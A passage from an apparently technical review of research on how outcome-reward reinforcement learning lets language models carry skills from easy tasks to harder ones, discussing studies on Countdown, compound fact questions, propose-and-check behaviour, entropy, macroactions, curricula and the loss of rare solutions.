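| [2] ÷ [2] | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| [1] ÷ [3] | 61% | 76% | 80% |

Park and colleagues attribute the weakness on right-heavy trees to the need to look ahead. To write A ÷ (B − C ÷ D), the model has to commit to dividing A before it has written the divisor. Two controls support this explanation. Results with prefix notation, in which each operator comes before its operands, were consistent with it. Supervised training on the same task led to a different order of learning, so the puzzles alone don't determine the order.

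Fractions may also contribute. A well-known puzzle of this shape is to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8. The solution is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), where the part in brackets has to equal 1/3, an unlikely number to aim for. In a subtraction of the shape [1] − [3], the three-number part is always a whole number if the target is a whole number. Consistent with this, the gap between left-heavy and right-heavy trees in the 1.5-billion-parameter model is 8 points for subtraction and 16 for division. In the 7-billion-parameter model, right-heavy trees do slightly better than left-heavy ones for subtraction but not for division. The 3-billion-parameter model's results don't support this explanation, since the gaps are only 2 points for subtraction and 1 point for division.

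Park and colleagues looked at a more realistic case, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model that writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. In the model's supervised training data, 35% of the proofs that split into two parts had the larger part second. On the same problems, the share was 29% in the final model's proofs, after reinforcement learning. The model from just before reinforcement learning wasn't available, so the change could have come from the supervised stage.

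The Countdown results also come from selected runs. Small models sometimes earned only the format reward and stopped solving puzzles, and Park and colleagues discarded unstable runs. They kept two of the three runs for each of the 1.5-billion and 3-billion-parameter models.

The units in this study come from arithmetic and from the experimenters' choice of which trees to treat as the same. Every correct answer has a tree, whether or not the model found the answer by building subtrees. But the order of learning comes from the models, and it shows that the tree structure captures something about what is difficult for them.

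### Skills for recalling and reading facts

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked what a model must already know before reinforcement learning can combine its abilities. They wrote biographies of fictional people and divided the facts into two groups. The model had to memorize one group during training, while the prompt supplied the other. The two skills were recalling facts from memory and finding them in the text.

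Answering a compound question requires combining information in the prompt with information in the model's memory. One example asks for the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor. The prompt contains the editor's name, but the identity of her business partner has to come from the model's memory. Questions took two to five such steps.

Cheng and colleagues first compared two kinds of supervised training for Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained one version only on the separate skills and the other directly on the compound questions. They then tested both on three kinds of compound questions. In the first, the sequence of relations, such as "business partner, then occupation", had appeared in training. In the second, the relations had appeared in training, but not in that sequence. The third and hardest kind included a relation that was absent from the training questions.

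| Supervised training on | Familiar sequence | New sequence | New relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two skills separately | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Compound questions | 90% | 76% | 18% |

The model trained on compound questions did far better on familiar material but worse when a relation was new. Cheng and colleagues conclude that it had memorized particular sequences.

They then gave several models the same reinforcement learning on 12,800 compound questions. The model with both separate skills nearly doubled its accuracy on all three kinds of question. Models with only one of the skills improved much less. Models that had practised a small number of compound questions also improved much less, even though they started at about the same accuracy as the model with both skills. Having both skills therefore predicted how much a model would gain, but its starting accuracy didn't.

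Cheng and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning had produced anything new by comparing each model's pass@k before and after it, for up to 512 attempts. The model that had learned the separate skills still did clearly better after reinforcement learning than before, even at 512 attempts. For the model that had learned compound questions directly, the improvement had practically disappeared by 32 attempts. They describe reinforcement learning as synthesizing a new skill in the first model and only amplifying an existing one in the second.

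The contrast is informative, but "new" is too strong because the correct answers may only have been rare before training. The changes in the errors are better evidence that the model had learned to connect its two sources, the prompt and its memory. Cheng and colleagues looked at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Before training, 86% of the errors involved a fact in the prompt, and the first error came on average 18.5% of the way through the solution. Afterwards, 70% involved a fact from memory, and the first error came on average 71.8% of the way through, usually at the last step.

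Reinforcement learning may not be essential for the first gains. Training on as few as 50 compound questions noticeably improved the model with both skills, whether by supervised training or reinforcement learning. But with 12,800 questions, accuracy on questions with new relations was more than twice as high after reinforcement learning as after further supervised training.

Here the experimenters chose to define the two skills by where the facts came from, memory or the prompt. Neither skill is a single step. Practice questions for each skill also took two to five steps, so the model already knew how to chain facts before reinforcement learning began and only had to learn to switch between the two sources. This may be why it combined its skills more readily than Yuan and colleagues' model, which had practised one function at a time.

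The study is also weaker evidence of easy-to-hard transfer than its results might suggest. Supervised training taught the separate skills, and reinforcement learning then used the compound questions themselves. The model could already answer about a quarter to a third of these, so it could earn some reward from the start. In the work by Yuan and colleagues, supervised training also taught the atomic skills, but the step from pairs of functions to longer chains did rely on outcome rewards for easier tasks.

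### Trying an answer and checking it

The skills discussed so far are specific to a subject, such as arithmetic or facts about people. Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *e3*, studied operations that a model can use on almost any problem, mainly proposing an answer and checking it. If a model learns on easy problems to keep proposing and checking answers until one passes, it could solve harder problems the same way by making more attempts.

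This works only if checking is easier than solving. Setlur and colleagues call this difference an asymmetry. In their definition, a policy chains operations p and q if its responses in which q follows p earn a higher average reward than its responses with p in general, even though a perfect policy would never need q. In Countdown, for example, p could be proposing an expression and q working out its value. A perfect player would write the right expression immediately, but an imperfect one benefits from checking.

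Proposing several answers and checking each one can raise a model's success rate substantially. If each proposal has a 10% chance of being right, and the model makes k independent proposals and checks them perfectly, it fails only when all k are wrong, which has probability 0.9^k. It therefore succeeds 65% of the time with ten proposals and 88% of the time with 20. If the model can't tell right answers from wrong ones, extra proposals help little.

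Setlur and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.2-3B on two tasks. On Countdown, where the model was better at checking answers than at finding them, reinforcement learning made responses longer and more accurate. Models trained with a limit of about 500 to 1,000 tokens continued to improve when they were allowed 8 to 16 times as many. On multiplication of long numbers, where the model seldom checked its work, allowing 16 times as many tokens raised accuracy by at most two percentage points.

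They then fine-tuned the model on correct multiplications from a stronger model, which included many checks, and repeated the reinforcement learning. This time responses grew longer, and accuracy continued to rise with length. This comparison is stronger evidence than the definition, which relies on a correlation between checking and reward. But the examples may also have taught the model to multiply better, so checking might not account for the whole difference. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites work by Gandhi and colleagues in which models that lacked habits such as checking and backtracking gained less from the same training, but gained much more after being shown examples rich in those habits.

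#### How failures make responses longer

Part of the effect comes from wrong answers. When a group of rollouts contains both successes and failures, the update makes every token in the failures less likely, including the marker that ends the response. The model becomes more likely to continue past that point, for example by writing "Wait" and checking again. If the longer response reaches the right answer, the reward reinforces the continuation.

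Setlur and colleagues tested this by removing the part of the update that comes from failures. On Countdown, the number of attempts per response and the response length then levelled off, and accuracy was lower. This could also help explain why rejection fine-tuning did so badly in the string experiment, since it learns only from correct solutions. The mechanism still needs occasional successes, because every advantage is zero in a group with no successes.

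#### Why easy problems came first

In the same study, models learned this habit better from easy problems alone than from a mixture of difficulties. Setlur and colleagues divided a set of mathematics problems into three levels of difficulty and trained models with a limit of 8,000 tokens. They then tested the models on AIME 2025, a hard American mathematics competition, with a limit of 32,000 tokens. The model trained only on the easy third did best, ahead of models also trained on medium or hard problems.

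According to Setlur and colleagues, hard problems often need more than 8,000 tokens, so training on them under that limit penalizes long responses that would have succeeded with more room, and the model learns to answer too soon. Easy problems leave room for several attempts and checks. The researchers therefore trained Qwen3-1.7B on easy problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens, then on medium and hard ones with a limit of 16,000.

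Its pass@1 on AIME 2025 rose from 35.5% to 43.8%, and its pass@32 from 65.2% to 67.2%. Setlur and colleagues present the second gain as a sign that the model discovered new solutions, but it amounts to less than one of the competition's 30 problems. The evidence that the model became more reliable is much stronger.

The experimenters named the operations and counted them crudely, splitting each response at blank lines and treating the pieces as separate attempts or checks. This works reasonably well in Countdown, where each attempt contains an equation that a program can read. But in ordinary mathematical reasoning, a paragraph may contain several operations or only part of one.

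The skills that Prakash and Buvanesh describe leave the model with fewer decisions to make. The habit of proposing and checking instead lengthens the search within each response, because the model goes through more candidates before it settles on an answer.

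## The view that learned behaviour makes the search smaller

Prakash and Buvanesh suggest that skills reduce a model's effective action space. Training changes only the probabilities of tokens, so the effective action space means the alternatives that the model samples with appreciable probability, as opposed to all that it could produce. The vocabulary stays the same, and the model still writes every step of a familiar routine one token at a time, with every other token keeping some probability, however small.

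### Counting the likely alternatives

Entropy turns this idea into a number. If the possible next tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and exp(H) is the effective number of choices. For four equally likely tokens, exp(H) is exactly 4. If one of them has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, exp(H) is about 1.2, although the model could still pick any of the four. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) uses entropy in this way to decide how many continuations to explore at each step.

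*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) extends the measure to whole responses. It treats writing as a walk down a branching tree and defines the branching factor as the number of branches each node would have in a perfectly regular tree with the same total entropy. Small differences in this factor compound over a long response. At 1,000 tokens, a factor of 1.2 corresponds to about 10^79 effective responses, and a factor of 1.1 to about 10^41.

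Correlations between a model's actions reduce the number of sequences it is likely to write, even if no single token becomes rarer. Suppose a model writes ten tokens, each either A or B, and each is A half the time. If it chooses them independently, there are 1,024 equally likely sequences. If the first token determines the rest, the model writes either ten As or ten Bs, so there are only two sequences, although each token is still A half the time.

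A correct solution can become easier to find in three ways:

- The policy has fewer likely alternatives at a decision.
- It makes fewer decisions, because one choice settles a longer stretch of text.
- It moves probability to the right alternatives.

Entropy doesn't measure whether a model favours the right options. If a model picks the right one of two options 10% of the time and training raises this to 90%, entropy is unchanged, and the effective number of choices is 1.4 both before and after. Entropy can also fall because the model has become certain of something wrong. Evidence that a search has become smaller is therefore of little use unless it also shows that the right options are still in it.

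### Macroactions and options

Researchers in reinforcement learning have long tried to shorten searches by giving agents longer actions. A macroaction is a fixed sequence of basic actions that the agent can choose as a single action. In 1999, Sutton, Precup and Singh developed the idea of an option, which is a sub-policy with its own rule for when to stop. An option picks its basic actions as it goes, so it can adapt to the situation.

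On the star graphs, a macroaction for following a branch would be a fixed list of node numbers, which would be useless on the next graph. An option such as "write the onward edge until there is none" would work on any graph and for branches of any length. If the model did learn a routine from the easier graphs, that routine must have been closer to an option.

Longer actions can also make a search harder. Suppose an agent has four basic actions and a task has a single ten-step solution. Choosing at random, the agent finds it on average once in 4^10 = 1,048,576 tries. If it gains a macroaction that covers five steps, and the solution is this macroaction used twice, the agent has to make only two correct choices among five actions, and it succeeds once in 5^2 = 25 tries. If the macroaction doesn't fit anywhere in the solution, the agent still needs ten correct choices, but now among five actions,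 and it succeeds once in 5^10 = 9,765,625 tries.

A language model can reduce this loss because it doesn't have to treat all its actions as equally likely. If it starts the routine with a probability of 1% at each decision, it loses only 10% of its successes on tasks where the routine doesn't fit. On tasks where the routine fits twice, it succeeds once in 10,000 tries, which is still about 100 times as often as without the routine. A model that recognizes where the routine belongs can avoid most of the trade-off.

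### When longer actions help

In *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024) analysed this trade-off for tasks in which actions have predictable effects and the only reward is for reaching a goal. A language model that writes a solution and receives an outcome reward fits that description. They wanted to know why most of the major successes of reinforcement learning did not use longer actions.

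They distinguish two kinds of difficulty. Exploration difficulty is how hard it is to find a solution, measured as the average of −ln q over the tasks, where q is the chance that a random policy solves the task. (The full definition also lets the policy stop at random, which the figures below ignore.) Learning difficulty is how hard it is to learn from experience once the agent has it. It is measured as the number of available actions times the average length of the shortest solution, because the agent has to try each action and pass information about the reward back through each step.

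For the ten-step task, the two measures come out as follows.

| Macroaction | Choices needed | Odds of random success | Exploration difficulty | Learning difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not available | 10 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 13.9 | 40 |
| Fits twice | 2 | 1 in 25 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Fits once | 6 | 1 in 15,625 | 9.7 | 30 |
| Never fits | 10 | 1 in 9,765,625 | 16.1 | 50 |

Suppose the macroaction fits twice in some tasks and not at all in the others. It then reduces average exploration difficulty if it fits in more than about 17% of tasks, but reduces average learning difficulty only if it fits in more than 25%. This agrees with a general result of Li and colleagues, who found that longer actions suit exploration better than learning from experience, and proved that in some environments they can make exploration easier while making learning harder.

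To test the two measures, they trained four standard algorithms on two grid worlds, a sliding-tile puzzle and a 2×2 Rubik's cube. They repeated the training in each environment with 31 sets of macroactions and once without any. A weighted combination of the measures predicted how much experience the algorithms needed, with most correlations around 0.7 or higher, but these figures are somewhat inflated because the weights were chosen to maximize the correlation.

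#### Compressible solutions

Longer actions help most when the solutions to different tasks share a lot of structure. Li and colleagues measure this by incompressibility, which is roughly the entropy of the tasks divided by the information needed to write out their solutions in basic actions. With four basic actions, a ten-step solution takes 20 bits to write out. If all 1,048,576 possible sequences are equally common as solutions, the entropy is 20 bits and the incompressibility is close to 1. If only 1,024 sequences occur, and they are equally common, the entropy is 10 bits and the incompressibility is about 0.5.

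They then measured how much an agent gains from options that a learning algorithm discovered by itself. The last column gives the experience needed with these options as a share of the experience needed without them.

| Environment | Incompressibility | Experience needed with options |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff-walking grid world | 0.00 | 0.0007% |
| Grid world with objects to visit | 0.15 | 0.023% |
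| Sliding-tile puzzle | 0.52 | 64% |
| 2×2 Rubik's cube | 0.81 | 73% |

The difference between the grid worlds and the puzzles is very large, but the two puzzles are within the margin of error of each other. Li and colleagues also set the share to 100% whenever the options didn't help, so any harm from the options would not appear in the table.

Li and colleagues prove that every possible set of macroactions increases learning difficulty if no two tasks share a solution and incompressibility is above a threshold, which is about 0.94 with four basic actions. They construct similar cases for exploration, in which the solutions look like random sequences and there is nothing to reuse.

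More flexible skills can compress more. A macroaction can only abbreviate a sequence that recurs exactly, whereas a skill with a loop can cover solutions that repeat the same step a different number of times. Star graphs are almost ideal for this kind of compression because one short procedure solves all of them. Mathematics problems that each depend on a different idea are much less compressible, which may be one reason Qu and colleagues saw so little transfer between them.

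The theory takes the longer actions as given. It explains when they would help an agent, but it does not show whether outcome rewards on easy tasks would lead a language model to develop them.

### Learning a smaller action space from expert data

In *Learning to Reason as Action Abstractions with Scalable Mid-Training RL*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) apply similar ideas to language models. They study mid-training, an extra stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model learns from expert data such as human-written code. They think the main purpose of this stage is to narrow the model's choices to a useful set, so that reinforcement learning doesn't have to explore the whole of language.

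They measure success by regret, which is the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward the trained model actually earns, and divide it into two parts:

regret = pruning error + reinforcement learning error

The pruning error is the reward lost because the smaller set of actions lacks something the tasks require. The reinforcement learning error is the gap between the best policy within the smaller set and the policy that training finds. Keeping every action makes the pruning error zero but leaves a vast space to search. Removing actions makes the search easier, but removing too many makes even the best available policy poor.

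One theorem describes how many expert demonstrations the model needs to keep the pruning error small. The number grows in proportion to the size of the smallest set of actions that is good enough for all tasks, but only with the logarithm of the total number of actions. The number needed therefore doubles if that set doubles in size, and roughly doubles if the total number of actions is squared.

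The other theorem gives an upper limit on how many rounds of improvement reinforcement learning needs. The limit grows with the number of actions in the smaller set and shrinks when each action lasts longer. It contains the factor 1/(1 − γ̄), where γ̄ depends on how much value a reward loses over the course of an action. If rewards lose 1% of their value per step, this factor is 100 for single-step actions and about 10 for ten-step actions. With ten-step actions, one choice carries information about the reward across ten steps.

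Longer actions look better in the analysis by Zhang and colleagues than in the one by Li and colleagues, partly because the two theories set up the comparison differently. Li and colleagues add longer actions to the basic ones, so every addition enlarges the set. Zhang and colleagues replace the basic actions with a small set of longer ones, so any harm appears as pruning error. They also assume that the useful longer actions are few because many tasks share them, which is the point in dispute when a model faces a new kind of task. Their limit on training rounds is proportional to the number of possible states, which is extremely large for text, so it indicates the direction of the effect but can't predict how long a real training run takes.

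#### Comments as longer actions

In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues treat a line of Python as a basic action and a short comment as a longer action that guides the next few lines. Their method, RA3, alternates between two steps. First, the model practises inserting comments into existing expert code. It receives a higher reward when a comment makes the following lines more predictable, and a small penalty for every comment. Then the model trains on the code with the new comments. Some of these comments name common techniques, such as breadth-first search.

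They compared RA3 with ordinary mid-training on the same code. The table gives the average pass@1 on four programming benchmarks, before any outcome-reward training.

| Model | No mid-training | Ordinary mid-training | RA3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.3% | 25.3% | 29.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 37.9% | 41.7% | 46.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 47.7% | 48.9% |

The gain over ordinary mid-training is between four and five points for the two small models but only 1.2 points for the largest. When Zhang and colleagues then trained the models with outcome rewards, those that had been through RA3 learned faster and reached higher final scores. The theory predicts this, but the comments also give the model a written plan to consult, which could help even if the model had just as many decisions to make. With a lower penalty, the model wrote a comment before nearly every line and, according to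 Zhang and colleagues, did no better than with ordinary mid-training, so the plans may need to cover several lines to be useful.

The study supports the idea that a smaller action space makes later reinforcement learning easier. But its longer actions come from expert code, so it doesn't show that outcome rewards on easy tasks can produce such a space.

### Searching among internal controllers

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* when they let reinforcement learning choose directly between longer actions. Their models control either an agent in a grid world or a simulated four-legged robot. The agent has to visit coloured locations in a given order and gets a reward only if it completes the whole sequence.

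Kobayashi and colleagues first trained a model to predict the movements of expert agents on easier tasks. Its internal activations came to represent which location an agent was heading for, although the model was never given this information. They froze the model and trained a second network, the metacontroller, to steer these activations. The metacontroller applies one setting for many steps before switching to another. It learned from recorded behaviour alone, without rewards, yet it switched almost exactly when the expert turned to a new location. Each setting therefore works like an option, such as "go to blue".

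The test tasks required longer sequences of locations, in new orders. When the model chose its movements one at a time, it completed about one test task in a million, so a million episodes would produce about one reward. GRPO failed to improve the model. When reinforcement learning instead trained the agent to choose between the metacontroller's settings, the agent reached a high success rate within a million episodes.

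One comparison suggests that a shorter search was only part of the benefit. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a version of the metacontroller that had to choose a new setting at every step. This version also started with a high success rate, so it found rewards easily, but it failed to learn from them. Each episode involved so many decisions that a single reward at the end apparently gave too little information about which decisions mattered. Longer actions can therefore help with learning as well as exploration, though Li and colleagues found them better suited to exploration.

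The result also raises a difficulty for the skill explanation. The model already represented the locations and could travel to each of them, but when it sampled one movement at a time, it mostly reproduced sequences like those in its training data and rarely tried new combinations. A language model might likewise have learned a useful routine but almost never start it where a new problem requires it.

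These were small models of movement, not language models, and Kobayashi and colleagues built the tasks from reusable parts. They suggest reasoning in language models as a direction for later work. In a related approach, *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR* (2026) steers a model's internal activations during training to make its rollouts more varied, and reports gains that persist after the steering is removed. However, it finds the steering directions by comparing successful rollouts with failed ones, so the method needs some successes to begin with.

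### Shorter problems as a way to make the search affordable

A curriculum can make a long search feasible without reducing the number of alternatives. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) joined grade-school mathematics problems into chains, using the answer to each problem as a number in the next. They rewarded only the final answer and lengthened the chains during training.

In the theoretical model, the chance of solving a chain is the product of the chances of getting each step right, given that the earlier steps were right. The quality of the training signal is proportional to this product times the number of rollouts. If the model being trained gets each step right half the time, it solves a single problem on half its attempts but a chain of ten only once in 1,024. Training directly on ten-step chains then requires about 500 times as many rollouts per update as training on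 single problems for an equally clear signal, and the number doubles with every further step.

Under a curriculum, the model trains on one-step chains until it solves them reliably, then on two-step chains, and so on. To solve ten-step chains half the time, it has to get each step right about 93% of the time before it moves on. As it nears that accuracy, failures at the newest step become rare, so each update needs more rollouts. Motwani and colleagues prove that the required number of rollouts grows linearly with chain length under the curriculum, but exponentially under direct training.

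The proof assumes that the model doesn't forget earlier steps. It also assumes that each position in the chain depends partly on its own parameters, so practice with three-step chains cannot teach the specific ability needed at step four. This second assumption rules out most of what the skill explanation proposes. The curriculum helps in this theoretical model because the policy completes the earlier steps more reliably and so reaches the new step more often, not because there are fewer likely alternatives.

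In the experiment, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 3.6% of five-problem chains before training. The curriculum raised this to 9.8%. With the same amount of computation, training only on five-problem chains lowered it to 1.5%, and training on an equal mixture of all lengths lowered it to zero. Scarce rewards alone don't easily explain these declines, since at a 3.6% success rate about a quarter of groups of eight rollouts would contain at least one success. It is also surprising that the mixture failed, because an equal mixture of easy and hard star graphs worked well.

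### What happens to entropy in language models

Most tokens in a response involve hardly any choice. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) calls the high-entropy positions "forking tokens" because the response can go in different directions there. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each update. Ignoring the other 80% did little harm, and it seemed to help the two larger models. A 1,000-token solution may therefore contain at most about 200 positions where reinforcement learning can make an important difference.

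High entropy doesn't always indicate a meaningful decision, though. *TreeAdv* (2026) uses entropy to choose where a rollout should branch, but excludes a list of tokens such as spaces and brackets. Even when the model is unsure about these tokens, they rarely change the substance of the solution.

#### Strategic phrases and routine steps

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate decisions about strategy from routine work. They collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. These groups include phrases such as "let's try a different approach". They call the tokens in these phrases planning tokens and all others execution tokens.

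During reinforcement learning, the entropy of execution tokens often fell sharply at first, as the models became more certain about routine steps. The variety of strategic phrases increased over a longer period, along with accuracy and response length. Some stronger models skipped most of the early phase. Fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens, so average entropy mostly reflects differences in wording and calculation. It can therefore fall while a model is trying more strategies.

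This pattern fits the search explanation well, because a model with dependable routines should be nearly certain while it carries one out and undecided about which to use next. But longer responses have room for more kinds of strategic phrases, so the greater variety could come from length rather than better planning. The phrase list also measures only what the model writes, so "Let's try a different approach" counts as a change of strategy even if the model then repeats the same calculation.

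Wang and colleagues also measured how varied the routine steps were after a given strategic phrase, which bears more directly on correlated actions. This variety hardly changed. If the phrase had become the start of a fixed routine, the steps after it should have become more predictable. However, they measured this across many problems, and a good routine produces different calculations for different problems. A fairer test would measure how predictable the steps after the phrase are within a single problem.

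They also changed training to reinforce planning tokens 20% more after a successful rollout and penalize them 20% less after a failed one. Qwen3-4B-Instruct then scored 73.1% on the 2024 AIME competition, compared with 68.5% under GRPO, and 65.1% on the 2025 competition, compared with 60.0%. Llama-3.1-8B improved slightly on some benchmarks and got worse on others. Increasing the entropy of all tokens alike made responses longer without consistently improving accuracy. The choice of strategic phrases therefore seems to have some practical value, at least for some models.

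#### Fewer openings in Countdown

Countdown allows a more exact measurement, because a program can list every valid solution. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) grouped solutions by their opening, the first number and the first operation. With the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and the target 24, for example, one opening is "4 ×". They then compared early and late training checkpoints of two 3-billion-parameter Qwen models, one trained with GRPO and the other with PPO, an older policy-gradient method.

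In the GRPO run, the entropy of the openings in correct solutions fell from 1.585 to 0.760, or from 4.9 effective choices to 2.1, while pass@1 rose from 12% to 43%. When Zhou and Li supplied a valid opening, the share of attempts that completed it correctly also rose, from 13% to 19% in the GRPO run and from 11% to 21% in the PPO run.

Training had thus reduced the number of likely alternatives and made the rest of the solution more reliable, but most of the narrowing happened in the choice of opening. Zhou and Li measured this by comparing the probabilities that each checkpoint assigned to the same set of valid solutions. In the PPO run, each token before the first operation became about 90 times less likely on average, compared with about 1.3 times for each later token.

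If skills make a search efficient, the search should narrow mainly inside the routines, and the choice between routines should stay open. Zhou and Li found roughly the opposite. Their task isn't an entirely fair test, because only six to ten tokens of arithmetic follow the first step, which leaves little room for a long routine. In tasks with longer solutions, more of the change might occur after the first step.

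Models can also become more accurate without this narrowing. Zhou and Li measured the entropy of the first calculation on six mathematics benchmarks for two 7-billion-parameter models, before and after outcome-reward training.

| Model | Effective first calculations | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, before | 2.9 | 37.9% | 75.4% |
| Qwen2.5, after | 2.1 | 51.0% | 76.0% |
| OLMo-3, before | 3.6 | 50.8% | 78.4% |
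| OLMo-3, after | 3.1 | 61.3% | 82.8% |

Both models gained more than ten points in pass@1, but OLMo-3 kept more of its openings and gained more in pass@64. OLMo-3 had supervised training and preference training before reinforcement learning, whereas the Qwen model went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The models also differ in other ways, so the earlier training may not be the only reason.

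Outcome rewards don't always produce an efficient search either. *JudgeRLVR* (2026) argues that they often lead to long, aimless trial and error, and proposes training a model to judge solutions before training it to write them. Compared with ordinary outcome-reward training, this shortened Qwen3-30B-A3B's responses to mathematics problems by 42% and raised its accuracy by 3.7 points, which suggests that ordinary training had left a good deal of unnecessary search.

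None of these measurements tracks what happens on hard tasks while a model trains only on easier ones. Star graphs would suit such a test, since researchers could train a model on Degree-5-Path-5 alone and measure its entropy on Degree-10-Path-10 at each checkpoint. If the search explanation is right, the effective number of choices should fall towards one over training at steps where the model follows a branch, but stay well above one where it picks the next branch. The fall should appear before the first correct answers on the hard graphs.

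### Losing the solutions that hard problems need

A smaller search space helps only if it still contains a solution. Outcome rewards favour whatever works most often during training, so a rare method that matters only for a few hard problems may disappear.

Suppose one method solves 90% of a set of problems, a second method solves the other 10%, and the model can't distinguish the two kinds of problem. It then earns the most reward by always using the first method. If it initially uses the second method 5% of the time, it has a 96% chance of solving a problem that needs that method at least once in 64 attempts. If training reduces the 5% to 0.01%, that chance falls below 1%. Average accuracy has gone up, but the model now almost never solves the hardest tenth of the problems, even with 64 attempts at each.

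In *Consistency Is Not Always Correct*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version of this. They represent reasoning as a path through a tree of steps, some likely and others very unlikely under the starting model. Easy paths contain only likely steps, while hard paths contain at least one unlikely step. Where an easy and a hard path separate, the step along the easy path has the larger advantage because it leads to a correct answer more often. As training continues, the probability of every hard path approaches zero, so the model eventually fails on all problems that only a hard path can solve.

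The proof assumes exact gradients and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. It also makes the strong simplification that the policy is given the type of question but not its details, so the policy can't learn to use the common method on one problem and the rare method on another of the same type. A real language model is given the whole question, so it could learn when each method applies, provided that both methods still earn some rewards. Bu and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large models.

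Zhou and Li's experiments show that such losses occur in practice. The table tracks their PPO run. Solution coverage is the share of all valid solutions that the model found in 320 attempts per problem.

| Training step | pass@1 | pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

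In the first 50 steps, the model learned to solve many more problems and found a wider range of solutions. Much of this improvement probably came from learning the answer format, since fewer than 3% of the starting model's responses were in a valid format. After step 50, the model solved fewer problems and its range of solutions narrowed. By step 275, it could no longer solve 33 problems that it had solved at step 50, even with 2,048 attempts at each, and it solved no new ones.

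By step 275, the model had stopped starting some solutions that it could often still complete. Zhou and Li identified 28 openings that the model had used at step 50 but never produced in 320 attempts at step 275. When they supplied these openings, the step-275 model completed them correctly 53% of the time, compared with 48% for the step-50 model. The movement agents that Kobayashi and colleagues trained could similarly reach each location but didn't try new sequences.

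Asking the model to use a different method barely helped. Blending some of its later layers with their values from step 50 worked better, raising solution coverage from 11.1% to 15.2% with no loss of accuracy. Supervised training on several solutions per problem preserved far more variety, with 71% coverage compared with 27% for the final GRPO model, but its pass@1 was lower, at 33% compared with 43%.

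Bu and colleagues prove that, in their setting, two common techniques help preserve rare solutions: penalizing drift from the starting model and leaving out easy questions. Leaving out easy questions from the beginning would remove the rewards that help a model past the zero-reward barrier, but these questions become less useful once the harder tasks have begun to produce rewards. Under GRPO, questions that every rollout answers correctly have no effect, so the greater risk comes from questions that the model usually but not always solves, because these continue to reinforce the common method.

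## The view that no separate skills are needed

In both the skill and search explanations, the model learns reusable pieces of behaviour from easy tasks. Two rival explanations don't involve such pieces. The first is that training on easy tasks improves a single general procedure, which the model runs for longer on hard tasks. The second is that training only makes the model more likely to do what it could already do.

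### Finding the end of a chain

Ran-Milo and colleagues developed the single-procedure view with a task that resembles a star graph but has no branches to choose between. The prompt lists the edges of two separate chains in any order, followed by a starting vertex. The model must name the last vertex of the chain that contains the starting vertex. If the chains are 1→2→3→4 and 5→6→7→8 and the starting vertex is 2, the answer is 4. The model writes one vertex at a time, and the rollout stops when it writes the end of either chain. The reward is 1 for the correct end and 0 for the other, so a model that picks an end at random earns a reward half the time.

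A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can't reliably name the answer without writing intermediate steps, because it has a fixed number of layers and longer chains need more consecutive steps. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that for any number of layers, there are chains and starting points for which the average reward stays below 1 by a fixed margin. The proof relies on a widely believed conjecture about what shallow circuits can compute. The result holds even if the model can write a constant number of intermediate steps. If it can write as many steps as the chain requires, a single layer is enough. At each vertex, the layer finds the edge that begins there and writes the vertex at its other end.

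A forward step goes to the next vertex in the chain, a backward step goes to the previous one, and a switch step goes to the other chain. The efficient solution, which Ran-Milo and colleagues call chain traversal, takes only forward steps. But a model that mostly steps backward, sometimes steps forward and almost never switches also earns a high reward. It moves back and forth along the right chain until it happens to reach the end, which may take thousands of steps. An outcome reward doesn't distinguish between these solutions, so the reward alone doesn't explain why a model would learn the efficient one.

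### What short examples contribute

Before training, the model in this theory sometimes jumps to an unrelated vertex, which is equally likely to be on either chain. After such a jump, it reaches the right end with probability 1/2. Its overall chance of success is therefore

S = (1 − h)S₀ + h/2

where h is the chance of a long jump before the rollout ends and S₀ is the chance of success without one.

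Suppose, as a simplification, that the model never steps backward, moves forward with probability r and otherwise jumps. From a vertex d steps before the end, it succeeds with probability (1 + r^d)/2. If r rises from 80% to 81%, the probability of success rises by half a percentage point from one step away, but by only 0.0006 percentage points from 50 steps away. A long example therefore gives almost no indication that moving forward is better, while a short one does.

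This obstacle differs from the zero-reward barrier because the model still earns a reward about half the time on long chains, but that reward is almost unrelated to the steps it took.

Ran-Milo and colleagues prove two results about training. In the first, a share c of the examples starts within a fixed number of steps of the end, and any others start much farther away. Training then makes every step a forward step with probability at least 1 − ε, in time at most proportional to n²/(cε²), where n is the length of each chain. This holds for every starting point, including ones farther from the end than any in training. Doubling the chain length quadruples the bound on training time, and reducing the error rate ε from 5% to 0.5% multiplies it by 100.

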